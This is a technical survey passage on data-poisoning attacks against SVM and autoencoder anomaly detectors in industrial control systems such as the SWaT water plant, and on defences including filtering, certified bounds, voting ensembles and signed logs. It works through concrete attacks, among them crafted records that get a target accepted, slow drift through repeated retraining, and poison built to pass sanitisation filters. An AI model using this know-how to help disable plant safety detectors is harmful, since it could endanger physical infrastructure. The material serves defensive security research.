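SWaT's attack records are also divided very unevenly among its attacks. *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) shortened one very long SWaT attack to 550 seconds, the average length, because every algorithm's score depended on whether it detected that attack. If the other 35 attacks average 550 seconds, they supply about 19,000 of the 54,621 attack records, and the long one supplies the rest. A detector that caught only the long attack would have a recall of about 65%, not far below the SVM's 71%. The benchmark may therefore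 show mainly how contamination affects the detection of a single attack.

The seven days of normal operation seem to be missing from the pool that Ozbek and colleagues used for the ten detectors that score single records. They describe the pool as the combined normal and attack files, but it has 449,919 records. *Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) gives exactly that number for the attack file alone, and another 495,000 readings for the normal file. *DKD-KAN* (2026) gives the attack file the same numbers of normal and attack records as the pool. If the seven days are missing, the SVM learned normal operation from the hours between attacks, some of which still showed the attacks' after-effects.

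The random split makes the test easier than real use, as it does in cross-validation, and the detector was never tested on a plant that had changed since training. Such change may explain why the one-class SVM of Inoue and colleagues performed so badly with scaling values from the normal week. Ozbek and colleagues kept the time order only for the LSTM autoencoder, which needs consecutive records, so its results aren't strictly comparable with the others.

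The detectors also received unequal tuning. Among the classical detectors, only the SVM and principal component analysis improved enough in a preliminary test to be tuned further. The researchers tried hundreds of configurations of the two neural networks and chose among the finalists partly by their F1 under 10% similarity-targeted injection. Although this selection favoured resistance to one of the three kinds of contamination, the networks still lost 0.302 and 0.442 in their worst cases.

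All the results come from one plant, and the benchmark did not include an attacker who optimised the contamination. The range of contamination levels is reasonable for accidental contamination. *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2025) reports that studies typically test 0% to 20%, and that anomalies make up a median of 5% of the records in 57 benchmark datasets of text and images. A working plant's log would usually contain far fewer. A small average loss is weak evidence of how much damage an attacker could do by calculating which records to add, as in the 2017 theorem on two-class SVMs.

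### Getting one chosen record accepted

An attacker may not care about the average F1. To overflow a tank, for example, the attacker needs the detector to accept a particular combination of valve, pump and level readings. Changing that record to look normal might defeat the attack, so the attacker adds other records to the training data until the detector accepts it. Bhargava and Clifton (2019), in *Poisoning Attacks Against SVM based Anomaly Detection Techniques*, tried to estimate how many added records this takes, so that a defender can judge the risk before knowing what the attack will be. Bhargava's dissertation, *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* (2019), gives the method and results in detail.

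Bhargava's estimate starts from the νn places that the SVM allows outside the boundary. If the attacker adds records that lie further out than the target, they take up these places, and some records that were outside have to come in. Any normal records that already lie further out than the target reduce the work. The expected number of records to add is therefore

νn − (number of training records already further out than the target)

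With 700 records and ν = 0.02, the first term is 14. If eight records already lie further out than the target, the attacker needs to add about six more. To estimate that second term without the data, Bhargava assumes that the records' distances from the boundary follow a bell curve. The argument is informal, because ν limits only how many training records fall outside the boundary, and the target need not be a training record.

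Bhargava tested two ways of making the records. The heuristic method starts from the target and steps further out, without optimisation. The optimised method assumes that the attacker knows the training data and the SVM's settings. It starts from a copy of the target and moves it along a gradient that brings the target's score closer to the threshold. It then adds the resulting record to the training data, retrains the SVM and repeats until the SVM accepts the target.

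The tests used 700 normal records at a time from network-intrusion, credit-card, thyroid and web-service data, and ν was just large enough for the clean detector to flag every target. These are the average numbers of added records:

| Kernel | ν | Optimised records | Heuristic records |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBF | 0.01–0.02 | 4 | 6.3 |
| Linear | 0.03–0.05 | 3.4 | 9.9 |
| Polynomial | 0.03–0.08 | 8.7 | 9.4 |

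Across the three kernels, the optimised attack needed 0.76% of the training data on average, and the heuristic one 1.22%. (The poster by Bhargava and Clifton gives 0.01%, which is probably a slip, since it would be less than one record out of 700.) With the RBF kernel, νn was 7 or 14, so four records were about 30% to 60% of νn. The rule for compact groups gave about 40% in the sensor example. Bhargava also found that the attacker had to add more records when ν was larger, as expected from the cap on the weights.

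The number of attack records, four in this case, grows with the log. The same share of a week of one-second records would be about 3,500 records, or nearly an hour of data. An intruder would need to hold the plant in the attack state for that long unnoticed, or write the records into the historian. None of Bhargava's data came from a plant, and the share needed for SWaT's 44 correlated columns might be larger or smaller.

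The false-alarm rate wouldn't warn the operators. With the RBF kernel, it fell after the attack in seven of the nine tests and stayed the same in one, because the wider boundary took in normal records that had been outside. (In the ninth test, on network traffic recorded in 2017, the dissertation lists a rise from 1% to 5%.)

Bhargava also ran the 2012 gradient attack by Biggio and colleagues against the same detectors. It got the target accepted every time on the credit-card data, but only once in ten attempts on two of the network datasets. That attack tries to raise the detector's total loss, which doesn't necessarily get a particular record accepted. The optimised attack aimed at the target succeeded every time.

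Bhargava's comparison of detectors ranks them in almost the opposite order to the SWaT benchmark. An attacker needed about 6% of the training data to defeat DBSCAN, a clustering method, and 1.4% to defeat the local outlier factor, but only 0.76% to defeat the one-class SVM. In the benchmark, the local outlier factor's performance collapsed and the SVM's barely changed. Bhargava's attacker only had to raise one record's score to the SVM's own threshold, which takes little weight. Ozbek and colleagues instead measured average performance on thousands of attack records, after adjusting the threshold to suit the contaminated model. An SVM can therefore keep most of its F1 score and still accept the one record an intruder needs it to accept.

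The attacker needs to know which detector the plant uses. When Bhargava trained the other detectors on records made to fool the RBF one-class SVM, the local outlier factor accepted the target in 43% of cases and DBSCAN in 8%.

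## Poisoning through sensors and repeated retraining

An attacker who can edit the historian can write any value into any record, but one who has taken over a level sensor can change only that sensor's column. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) describes an attacker who controls sensors. In its scenario, the sensors are spread over a large area, while the PLC is in a guarded building. The attacker can replace or reprogram a sensor, or send false data along its cable, but can't enter the network beyond the PLC. The PLC controlling the running plant therefore receives the same false readings as the detector.

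### One false column among true ones

Physical laws and control rules relate a plant's signals to one another. *PIA* (2026), a paper on detectors built from such relations, assumes that a capable attacker keeps each altered signal inside its normal range. That may not be enough to evade a detector that compares signals. Suppose a tank's level rises by 0.5 mm a second whenever the valve is open and the pump is off. If the attacker makes the reported level fall by 0.5 mm a second instead, every reading stays in range. But a record that holds the level now and 100 seconds later shows a 50 mm drop, while the open valve and idle pump imply a 50 mm rise.

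*No Need to Know Physics* tests the two-class SVM that Chen, Poskitt and Sun had trained on faulty controller code against an attacker who falsifies sensor readings. Each record held three sensor values and the same three values 100 time steps later. When the attacker replaced the readings during attacks with each sensor's average, or with random noise of matching mean and spread, the detector still caught every attack record. Replaying old normal data on all three sensors cut recall to 0, but replaying it on two cut recall only to 0.77. Without the delayed values, reporting each sensor's normal median hid every attack. A one-class SVM trained only on normal records, with the delayed values, resisted about as well as the two-class one.

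These were evasion tests, but a poisoner faces the same obstacle if a plant retrains only on records that raised no alarm. Monitoring many signals doesn't guarantee protection, though. In the same paper, the recall of a detector built on rules mined from 43 signals fell from 0.47 to 0.01 when the attacker falsified four of those signals.

The controllers react to false readings too. If a sensor reports a falling level, the PLC may let in more water, and the real tank fills while the attacker is poisoning the detector. A separate high-level switch, a safety shutdown or an operator walking past the tank can end the attempt early.

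Overlapping windows increase a false reading's influence on training but make it harder to hide. With 20-row windows, all 20 feature vectors that contain one false second have to look normal, or the plant will leave them out of the training data. Kravchik and Shabtai point out that the stretch of false readings must therefore be much longer than the attack it is meant to hide. In their later tests on artificial waves, each poisoning sample lasted 1,000 time steps, while the attack it helped to hide lasted 40.

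### Retraining on records that raised no alarm

Plants retrain their detectors because their signals drift. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, cite tests on two recordings of the same testbed, made at different times. The signals had drifted so much between recordings that a detector trained on the older data was useless, and retraining on new data solved the problem. The three researchers retrain their own detector only on records that raised no alarm, assuming that real drift is gradual.

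For a two-class SVM, this filter blocks the single extreme record of Park and colleagues. A record that raises no alarm has a score of at most 0, so if the plant labels it normal, its hinge loss under the current rule is at most 1. In the four-reading example (normal 0 and 1, attack 3 and 4, C = 1), a supposedly normal reading of 104 would raise an alarm, so it would never enter the training set.

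A slow attack can get past the filter. Suppose that the attacker reports three readings just below the alarm threshold before each retraining, and that the plant adds them to its old records as normal:

| Retraining | False readings added as normal | Alarm threshold afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | none | 2 |
| First | three of 1.9 | 2.81 |
| Second | three of 2.8 | 3.51 |
| Third | three of 3.5 | none, since every reading scores −1 |

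Each false reading passes the detector in use at the time. After the second retraining, the detector misses a reading of 3, although that reading is still labeled as an attack in its training set. After the third, it can never raise an alarm.

The attack needs three readings a round because C caps the weight of each record, and the false records together must have as much weight as the attack records they counteract. By the same reasoning, silencing a detector trained on SWaT's 54,621 attack records could take about as many false records near the boundary, or about 15 hours of false readings.

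A one-class SVM is trained without attack records, which could otherwise help keep its boundary from shifting. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) analyzes how much effort an attacker needs to shift a simpler detector gradually. That detector keeps the mean of its training records and raises an alarm when a new record lies further than a distance r from the mean. With an RBF kernel, it is equivalent to a one-class SVM with ν = 1 and a separately chosen threshold, because at ν = 1 the cap on the weights gives every training record the same weight.

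The attacker's best record lies on the line from the mean to the planned attack, at distance r from the mean, the farthest the detector accepts. If the mean covers n records and each new record has a weight of 1/n in the updated mean, each such record moves the mean by r/n. To get an attack accepted at a distance of 4r, the attacker has to move the mean by 3r, which takes 3n records, or 3,000 when n is 1,000. If the detector instead keeps all its old records at full weight, each new record moves the mean less than the last, and the same shift takes about n(e³ − 1), or 19,000 records. A shift of 10r takes 10,000 records if old records are forgotten and about 22 million if they are not. Forgetting lets a detector follow real drift, but it also reduces the number of records an attacker needs to shift the mean.

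Kloft and Laskov show that an attacker who supplies only a limited share of the records has a strictly bounded gain. If that share is p, the false records push the mean outwards at a rate proportional to p·r, while the normal ones pull it back at a rate proportional to (1 − p) times the distance it has moved. These rates balance when the mean has shifted by roughly r·p/(1 − p). An attacker who supplies 10% of the records can therefore move the mean by only about 0.11r, and a shift of 3r would require 75%.

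This limit is more useful on a computer network, where an attacker's packets mix with everyone else's, than in a plant. A compromised sensor writes its false value into every record during the attack, so p can reach 100% for that column. The main restraints on the attacker are then the true readings in the other columns and the plant's reactions.

With the small ν that plants use, a one-class SVM's boundary depends much more on records at its edge. If ν is 0.01 and more than 1% of a week's records, or about 1 hour and 40 minutes of data, hold the same false values, the retrained detector must accept those values, because at most a share ν can lie outside. But these records enter the training data only if the old detector accepts them. In the example with two normal readings, 0 and 1, the accepted region ran exactly from 0 to 1, so retraining on accepted readings alone could not widen it.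 An operator who wants the detector to follow real drift has to set a looser threshold, which allows false drift to the same extent.

### Neural detectors trained on SWaT

The three studies closest to this problem all attack detectors built on autoencoders, neural networks that compress a short window of records and then reconstruct it. At each time step, the detector finds the largest gap between a reported signal and its reconstruction. It raises an alarm if this gap stays above a threshold for a whole detection window. The attacker controls one sensor, knows the detector completely, and wants to get one planned attack past it without causing false alarms on normal data.

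Kravchik and Shabtai tried two poisoning methods in 2020. Interpolation starts from readings that raise no alarm and moves them halfway towards the planned attack. If the new readings raise an alarm, the program takes a smaller step. Otherwise it adds them to the training data, retrains the detector, and continues from there until the attack itself raises no alarm. The back-gradient method runs the training steps in reverse to calculate how a small change in the poisoned readings would change the network's error on the attack. The 2012 attack by Biggio and colleagues made a similar calculation for an SVM.

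Kravchik and Shabtai took ten sensor-spoofing attacks from the SWaT attack log and gave the detector the spoofed sensor and one related signal. Neither poisoning method could hide any of the ten at full size. When they shrank the attacks, four went undetected. One of them, attack 31, needed no poisoning because its shrunken version was already below the threshold of 0.2. Halving the threshold stopped it, and adding two more related signals to the detector stopped the other three. They concluded that such detectors "cannot easily be manipulated".

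The 2021 study found nearly the opposite. It tested seven of the ten attacks, all on tank-level sensors, using three or four signals and windows of 2, 10, 20 and 30 time steps, for 28 combinations of attack and window length. Interpolation hid the attack in 25 combinations and the back-gradient method in 20. Every attack went undetected in at least one combination. Most needed only one to three poisoning samples at the shortest window, but attack 36 needed 35 with interpolation and 20-step windows. Attack 16, in which the reported level falls by 1 mm a second, went undetected only at the shortest window once the team had lowered the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1.

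A sample here is a stretch of readings that covers at least one full cycle of the signal, such as a tank filling and emptying. If a cycle took an hour, 35 samples would mean at least 35 hours of false readings. On the artificial waves, the poison was often several times longer than the original training data. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai warn that a long attack leaves time for real drift to undo the poison and for operators to notice it.

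### Why the two SWaT results differ

The later paper does not discuss the 2020 result, so the explanation has to come from the two set-ups:

| | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the attack data | Recorded SWaT attacks | Attacks simulated on the normal week's data |
| Attacks tried | 10 | 7 |
| Signals in the detector | 2, and 4 in further tests | 3 or 4 |
| Window length | 2 | 2, 10, 20 and 30 |
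| Hidden at the size tested | 0 of 10 | 7 of 7, each in at least one combination |

The attack data probably matters most. Many of the recorded false values lay far outside the training range. In attack 32, for instance, the false level reached 1.814 on a scale where the highest training value was 1.0, and the two attacks on a flow sensor went much further. In 2021 the team didn't have the true readings behind the recorded attacks, so they applied similar changes to normal data. No change was larger than the sensor's whole normal range, and the set no longer included the flow attacks.

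Related sensors seem to protect a detector well against values it has never seen, but less well against ordinary values at the wrong time. Window length and the number of signals can't explain the difference between the 2020 and 2021 results. The 2020 detector used the shortest window, which was the easiest to poison in 2021. Poisoning failed in 2020 when the detector used four signals, but it succeeded against several four-signal detectors a year later.

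The 2021 study also tested ways to make poisoning harder. With longer windows, an attack usually needed more poisoning samples, and going from 1 to 40 steps lowered the average F1 on SWaT only from 0.846 to 0.824. On artificial data, one attack needed 8 and 5 samples against single detectors with windows of 2 and 22 steps, and 62 when the two detectors ran side by side.

### A simulated plant that reacts

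Both studies used stored data, so the valves and pumps couldn't respond to the poison. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) extended the work to two more water datasets and to the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant. The simulated plant has 41 measurements and 20 controllers, and it shuts down when its pressure, temperature or liquid levels cross set limits.

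The attacker aims to force a shutdown by falsifying one sensor's readings without setting off an early alarm. In one attack, the sensor reports too much liquid flowing out of a vessel called the separator. The controller closes the valve, and liquid builds up. When the false reading ends almost three hours later, the controller receives the true, low flow reading and opens the valve wide. The liquid floods the next vessel, and the safety system stops the plant.

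Poisoning this plant's training data was much harder than poisoning a stored log. Each poisoning sample is a weaker version of the attack, so it can shut the plant down too early. It also disturbs other signals, which can raise an alarm. In tests of one attack, earlier poisoning made shutdowns more frequent at every attack size. The attacker needed two extra models, one to predict how the other signals would respond to the false reading and one to estimate the chance of a shutdown. The attacker injected poison only when that chance was below a set limit, typically 40%, and launched the attack only when it was above 80%.

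With this help, interpolation worked for all four attacks, using 4 to 11 samples. Without poisoning, each attack raised between 73 and 349 alerts. After poisoning, three raised none, and the separator attack raised 71, all immediately before the shutdown and too late to help. The team didn't use the back-gradient method here because its results were too erratic.

The result depends on what the attacker knows about the plant and the detector. To train the two extra models, the team made many trial attacks on the same simulator they later attacked. An intruder in a real plant would need a good simulator of it, since trial attacks on the plant itself would cause the shutdowns the attacker wants to avoid. In tests on artificial data, poison that the team calculated for the autoencoder failed in all 70 settings against a convolutional network, a different type of neural detector.

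### What carries over to SVM detectors

No published experiment appears to have poisoned an SVM detector through the sensors of a real or simulated plant. The only online poisoning studies that Ozbek and colleagues cite in this field are Kravchik's. *No Need to Know Physics* attacked an SVM by falsifying sensor readings from a simulated plant, but only after training. Moradpoor and colleagues poisoned an SVM on data from a simulated plant, but they reversed labels directly instead of sending false readings through a sensor.

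Someone poisoning an SVM should face the same correlated signals, reacting controllers, safety shutdowns and filter before retraining, because these obstacles don't depend on how the detector was trained. Interpolation would carry over to SVMs, since it only requires the attacker to retrain a copy of the detector and check for alarms. For the back-gradient method, an attacker could substitute the gradients that Biggio and colleagues derived for two-class SVMs or those that Bhargava used for one-class SVMs.

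The counts of poisoning samples do not apply to SVMs, because an autoencoder compares each reported value with a reconstruction, while an SVM scores the whole record. The poison did not transfer even between two kinds of neural network. Short windows are a particular concern because the autoencoders were easiest to poison with windows of two time steps, and SVM detectors also tend to use short windows. An SVM that covers the distant past with a few delayed values, like the one with a 100-step delay, might resist poisoning better without needing a long input vector, but the only evidence for that design comes from attacks made after training.

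## Filtering, certifying and protecting the training log

A plant can't always keep bad records out of its historian, but its engineers can choose which records reach the training program. *Defending SVMs against Poisoning Attacks* (2020) treats poisoned records as outliers, which engineers can either delete before training or make less influential by changing the training, for example with a capped loss. Deletion is simpler because it works with any existing detector, but it fails when the poisoned records don't look like outliers.

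### Records that disagree with their neighbours

*Curie* (Laishram and Phoha, 2016) filters the training data of two-class SVMs that are retrained at intervals. A poisoned record often has ordinary values and the wrong label, so a search for odd values alone would miss it. Curie groups similar records with DBSCAN, which treats each dense region of the data as a cluster. It then adds the label, multiplied by a large weight, to each record as an extra column and measures the average squared distance from each record to ten random members of its cluster. A record whose label differs from most of its cluster gets a large distance. Curie deletes records whose distance is more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, which would be the top 5% if the distances were normally distributed.

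Laishram and Phoha tested the filter with a linear SVM on 2,500 images of the digits 0 and 1. They made the poisoned images with the 2012 gradient attack:

| Poisoned images added | Accuracy without Curie | Accuracy with Curie |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| 25 (1%) | 95.8% | 99.1% |
| 75 (3%) | 93.4% | 99.1% |
| 125 (5%) | 85.1% | 99.0% |

The Curie evaluation used cross-validation, and the paper describes no separate clean test set. If the test images also included poisoned ones, recognising one of these correctly counted as an error, which would exaggerate the fall in accuracy without Curie by up to five points in the last row. Accuracy also depended on the label weight. With 2% poison, it was at least 99% for weights from 100 to 5,000, but 91.7% for a weight of 10,000, which is worse than the 95.7% without any filter.

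In a plant log, Curie could also delete correctly labelled attack records. When an attack shifts a tank level by a few millimetres, its records fall into a cluster of normal records, where their attack label gives them the same large distance as poisoned records. A two-class SVM needs these records to detect small attacks.

An attacker who knows the method could place the poisoned records away from the other records. If DBSCAN groups them into a separate cluster, they all have the same label, so the label column adds no distance between them. Laishram and Phoha knew of no attack that could pass a filter and still poison the classifier, but they left open whether one was possible.

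### Cleaning data without labels

A one-class SVM's training set has no labels to compare, so a filter has to rely on the records' positions. *Defending OC-SVM based IDS from poisoning attacks* (Zhang, Cushing and Grosso, 2022) describes a filter for the training data of a detector that monitors system calls, the requests a program makes to its operating system. Each record holds the relative frequency of every type of call in one trace. The filter uses the clustering algorithm DBSCAN, which keeps a record if it has at least 100 neighbours within a set radius, or if it lies within that radius of a record that does. If the kept records form one cluster, the filter deletes everything else and the detector is trained on that cluster. If they form several, the filter alerts an expert.

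The team added attack traces to the training data, in numbers equal to 5% to 20% of the normal traces. They tested on equal numbers of normal and attack traces, so guessing would score 50%. When they added the attack traces farthest from the boundary, a share below 10% cut the SVM's accuracy to about 50%. With the filter, accuracy on one attack type in a public dataset was 84%, compared with 85% for clean training data. The filter's performance depends on the distance measure: straight-line distance worked best, and two of the six measures they tried failed to separate attacks from normal traces.

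A plant would trigger the expert alert far more often than a database server does, because filling, draining and cleaning a tank may form separate clusters even in a clean log. Zhang and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the filter. Such an attacker could avoid both the alert and the deletion by adding enough intermediate records to join normal operation and the planned attack into one dense region. The interpolation attacks on SWaT's neural detectors produced a similar gradual series of records.

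Dutta, Mukhoty and Shukla (2020), in *Unsupervised Learning Based Robust Multivariate Intrusion Detection System for Cyber-Physical Systems*, repair the log instead of deleting rows. Their program splits the table of sensor values into a regular part, in which the columns vary together in a few directions, and a sparse part that holds the corrections. On all 449,919 rows of SWaT's attack log, including the 12% recorded during attacks, the regular part varied in only 18 independent directions out of 51. Their detector, which is not an SVM, then flagged two tank-overflow attacks that a competing detector missed. They report results for individual attacks but no missed-attack or false-alarm rates. The split assumes that corruption is scattered, but an attacker who holds one sensor at a plausible value for days would probably leave a regular pattern, which the program might keep.

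Weerasinghe (2019), in *Novel Defenses Against Data Poisoning in Adversarial Machine Learning*, proposes two defences for SVMs that keep every record. One projects the data onto fewer, chosen directions, so that changes along the discarded directions disappear. This could remove a backdoor that uses a direction the clean data doesn't, provided that the poisoned records don't influence the choice of directions. The other defence estimates how many dimensions the data fill around each record, which helps to distinguish altered or relabelled records from genuine ones, and gives suspect records less weight in training. If poisoned records get a tenth of the usual weight, an attacker needs about ten times as many for the same total influence. Rare but genuine records also lose influence. An attacker who knows how the weights are calculated could try to craft records that receive high weights.

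### Poison that passes the filter

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, gave the answer that Laishram and Phoha had left open. They built attacks to get past five common filters, although Curie was not among them:

| Filter | Records it deletes |
|---|---|
| Class centre | Those far from the average of their own class |
| Slab | Those far from that average along the line between the two class averages |
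| Loss | Those that an SVM trained on the whole log fits badly |
| Subspace | Those far from the data's main directions of variation |
| Nearest neighbour | Those far from their fifth-nearest neighbour |

Each filter removed 5% of each class, and the attacker could add records equal to 3% of the clean data. The attacks raised a linear SVM's error against every filter on two text problems, from 3% to 24% for spam and from 12% to 29% for film reviews. Older attacks that were not designed to evade the filters failed, so a plant that tests its filter only against published attacks could easily overestimate how well it works.

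The attacks rely on coordinating the poisoned records. Filters based on neighbours, loss or subspace score a record partly by the others in the log, so each record in a tight poisoned group looks normal. Koh and colleagues prove that grouping barely weakens the attack, since two distinct records, one per class, can reproduce the effect of any larger set on a two-class SVM if the filter's limits stay fixed. Class-centre and slab filters depend on the class averages, which hardly move when only 3% of the data is false, so the attacker instead keeps the records within those filters' limits.

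In a plant log, the records of one unnoticed attack are so alike that they form clusters without any planning. A nearest-neighbour filter would not flag them.

Stronger regularisation tightens the stability bound but does not reliably help either. Koh and colleagues found that it can make an SVM more vulnerable, because the SVM becomes less able to fit the few poisoned records without changing its predictions on other records.

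The attacks did not work on every dataset. They hardly changed the error on images of the digits 1 and 7, and they raised it from 1% to 8% on photographs of dogs and fish. The attacker also knew the clean training data and the test set, which an intruder in a plant might not know.

### The rare but normal records

Deleting 5% of a week of one-second records removes 30,240 rows, or 8.4 hours of operation. A plant that cleans its filters for half an hour a day spends 3.5 hours of that week cleaning. A data filter that ranks records by their distance from the average could delete all the cleaning records, and a one-class SVM trained on the rest would raise an alarm at every cleaning. Deleting 5% of SWaT's 54,621 attack records removes 2,731, equivalent to nearly four 12-minute attacks.

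Engineers could filter each operating mode separately, comparing rows logged during cleaning only with each other. That requires a reliable record of the plant's mode, and an attacker who can alter that record could hide false rows in a mode with few other rows.

### A limit on the damage after filtering

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, asked how much harm any attack could do once a filter has limited what it can add. Suppose that a log has n clean records and the attacker adds εn more. Let ŵ be the classifier trained on all of them, and let w be any other linear classifier. Leaving out regularisation,

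(clean loss of ŵ)/n ≤ (clean loss of w)/n + ε M(w)

where M(w) is the largest hinge loss that w gives to any record the filter would let through. The argument takes three steps. The loss of ŵ on the clean records is at most its loss on the whole set, because no loss is negative. Its loss on the whole set is at most that of w, because training minimised it. And each of the εn added records costs w at most M(w).

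In the four-reading example, the clean line is h(x) = x − 2. If the filter accepts records labelled normal only up to 1.5 and records labelled attack only from 2.5, the highest loss an accepted record can have on this line is 0.5. If the attacker then adds 10% more records, the average clean loss after training is at most 0.05. Every misclassified record has a loss of at least 1, so at most 5% of the clean records can be misclassified. If the filter accepted any reading from 0 to 5 under either label, the highest loss would be 4, and the limit on misclassified clean records would rise to 40%.

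Steinhardt and colleagues compute the w that gives the lowest limit, and the same calculation produces an attack that often comes close to it. They combined the class-centre and slab filters and tried two versions, one with the true class averages and one with averages calculated from the poisoned data. These are the highest errors when the attacker adds 30%:

| Images | Error on clean data | Filter with true averages | Filter with poisoned averages |
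|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1% | at most 4% | 40% |
| Dogs and fish | 1% | at most 4% | 22% |

The calculated limits were 7% and 10% when the filter used the true averages. When it used averages from the poisoned log, the attacker could shift them and rotate the slab until distant records passed. Both image sets remained safe when the attacker added 5% or less.

Film reviews were much harder to protect. Adding 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23%, even when the filter knew the true class averages. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the 89,527 word columns, most of them irrelevant, and to class averages that lie close together. A plant has far fewer columns, but small attacks also lie close to normal operation. If an attack class includes both overflowing tanks and stopped pumps, its average may not resemble any actual attack.

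The limits assume that errors on new data match errors on the training data, and that the filter deletes no important clean records. Calculating them requires the clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend them for comparing designs before deployment.

### Detectors that vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gives a guarantee against poisoning without judging whether any record is poisoned. The method splits the training data into k parts, trains a separate classifier on each, and uses the majority vote. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) describes assigning each record to a part with a hash function, which turns the record's values and label into a number from 0 to k − 1. The other records don't affect the assignment, so adding or deleting one record changes one part and at most one vote.

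Suppose that 101 detectors vote on a new record, 90 for attack and 11 for normal. An attacker who has added 39 training records can change at most 39 votes, which leaves at least 51 for attack and at most 50 for normal, so the verdict stays the same. Altering a record counts as one deletion and one addition, which can change two votes, so the verdict is guaranteed to stay the same for up to 19 alterations.

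On handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee at least half of the test classifications against more than 500 added images, less than 1% of the 60,000 training images. On small colour photographs, they could guarantee half against only nine added images. A second version of the method covers attackers who can change only labels. It lets every classifier use all the measurements, but only the labels from its own part of the training data. This version would suit a plant whose operators trust its historian more than its attack timeline.

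*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) splits the data into smaller parts than the earlier scheme and gives each part to several classifiers, which improves the guarantees. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* argues that both schemes come within a constant factor of the best possible protection if its conjecture holds and the classifiers learn from as few records as possible. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger doesn't work without poisoned training data.

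None of these papers tests a plant log, where hashing individual records would work badly. If a 12-minute attack were logged as normal, its 720 rows would be spread over all 101 parts, and the guarantee covers only 39 additions. An engineer could instead train each detector on one day of data. The whole attack would then affect only one vote, and the guarantee would apply to the number of tampered days, as long as the attacker can't change time stamps. All detectors would also need fixed column scaling, since one extreme value could otherwise influence every part.

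Training a separate detector on each day's records makes rare operations harder to learn. A cleaning routine that runs once a week appears in only 14 or 15 of the 101 days, so the other detectors might outvote those that recognise it and raise a false alarm each time. However, if the training time of a kernel SVM grows with the square of the number of records, training all 101 small detectors takes about 1% of the time needed to train one large detector.

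### Guarantees about smart-meter thresholds

*Mitigating Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on CPS Anomaly Detection* (Abedzadeh and Bhattacharjee, 2025) uses "provable guarantees" in a different sense. Its detector monitors 200 household electricity meters as a group. Each day it calculates the ratio of two kinds of average consumption, adds up recent departures from the expected range, and raises an alarm when the sum crosses a learned threshold. The attacker makes some meters under-report power for three months of the training period, which widens the thresholds.

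Their proofs compare loss functions for learning the thresholds. Under the Cauchy loss, which grows only logarithmically, a large error has less influence than under the Huber loss, which grows in a straight line. The proofs do not say how many altered readings a threshold can withstand. In the experiments, the Cauchy loss also limited the money lost to undetected attacks better, but it cost more false alarms. These are the average numbers of days between false alarms for the versions that weigh errors above and below the threshold differently:

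| Loss | Clean training data | Poisoned training data |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 364 | 334 |
| Squared error | 364 | 365 |
| Huber | 364 | 314 |
| Cauchy | 45.5 | 115 |

The Cauchy loss gives less weight to unusual but genuine days as well as to false ones, which is probably why the thresholds are tighter. Because poisoning is rare, Abedzadeh and Bhattacharjee recommend the Huber loss.

They also calculate the cost of an undetected attack instead of the missed-attack rate, because an attacker who knows the threshold can always stay just below it. If 120 meters each under-report by 100 watts and electricity costs 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, the utility loses about $35 a day. A water plant could do the same calculation for tank level, measuring the undetected error in millimetres.

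### Poisoned training and falsified commands together

ul Abdeen, Roy and colleagues (2024), in *Defense against Joint Poisoning and Evasion Attacks*, consider a system that sends power commands to solar panels and batteries. An attacker may have altered the training log and may also falsify commands after training. Each device predicts its next command from the local load and its own maximum output, and raises an alarm when the real command differs from the prediction by more than a threshold. The predictor is a linear regression, not an SVM.

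Training minimises

½ Σ (a·xᵢ − pᵢ + δᵢ)² + λ Σ |δᵢ|

where a holds the regression coefficients, xᵢ the inputs, pᵢ the recorded command and δᵢ a correction for a command that may be false. With λ = 5, a command of 90 kW where the model predicts 50 gets a correction of 35, so it pulls on the fit with a strength of 5 instead of 40. An outer step then chooses λ and the alarm threshold to detect attacks as well as possible in 200 trusted, labelled records, 40 of them anomalies.

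The main training set had 1,000 unlabelled records. The table compares the method with ordinary regression when 30% of those records held commands altered by 100%. The ordinary version also used the trusted records to set its threshold:

| Change to commands after training | Accuracy, new method | Accuracy, ordinary regression | Recall, new method | Recall, ordinary regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
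| 40% | 83.6% | 71.1% | 63.2% | 47.3% |
| 70% | 93.4% | 76.9% | 83.2% | 59.0% |
| 100% | 92.9% | 83.5% | 81.6% | 69.4% |

When the attacker had poisoned only 10% of the records, the new method's accuracy was at most three percentage points higher. Both kinds of attack changed commands by a set percentage plus a little noise, without searching for the most harmful or best-hidden values. An attacker who knows the method could shift many training commands in the same direction by less than λ, and the correction would not change them. The trusted records must also be protected from tampering, because anyone who alters them can influence both λ and the threshold.

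### Signed records and a trusted reference set

Filters can only estimate which records someone changed, while a digital signature reveals some changes directly. When a reading arrives, a device computes a short code from the row and a secret key. If someone later edits the row, the code no longer matches. If each code also depends on the previous one, deleted or inserted rows can be detected too. A 32-byte code per second adds less than 3 MB a day. Zhang and colleagues' system similarly signs the finished detector, and each machine verifies it before use.

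Signing protects a record only against changes made after it is signed. A false reading from a compromised sensor still gets a valid signature, as do records made during an attack that nobody noticed. Dutta and colleagues point out that Modbus, a common industrial protocol, neither encrypts packets nor verifies who sent them, so an attacker on the network can change a value before it reaches the signing device. Labels need signatures as well. When staff correct an attack timeline, they should add a new signed version and keep the old one, because an honest correction and a malicious one look alike if they overwrite the original.

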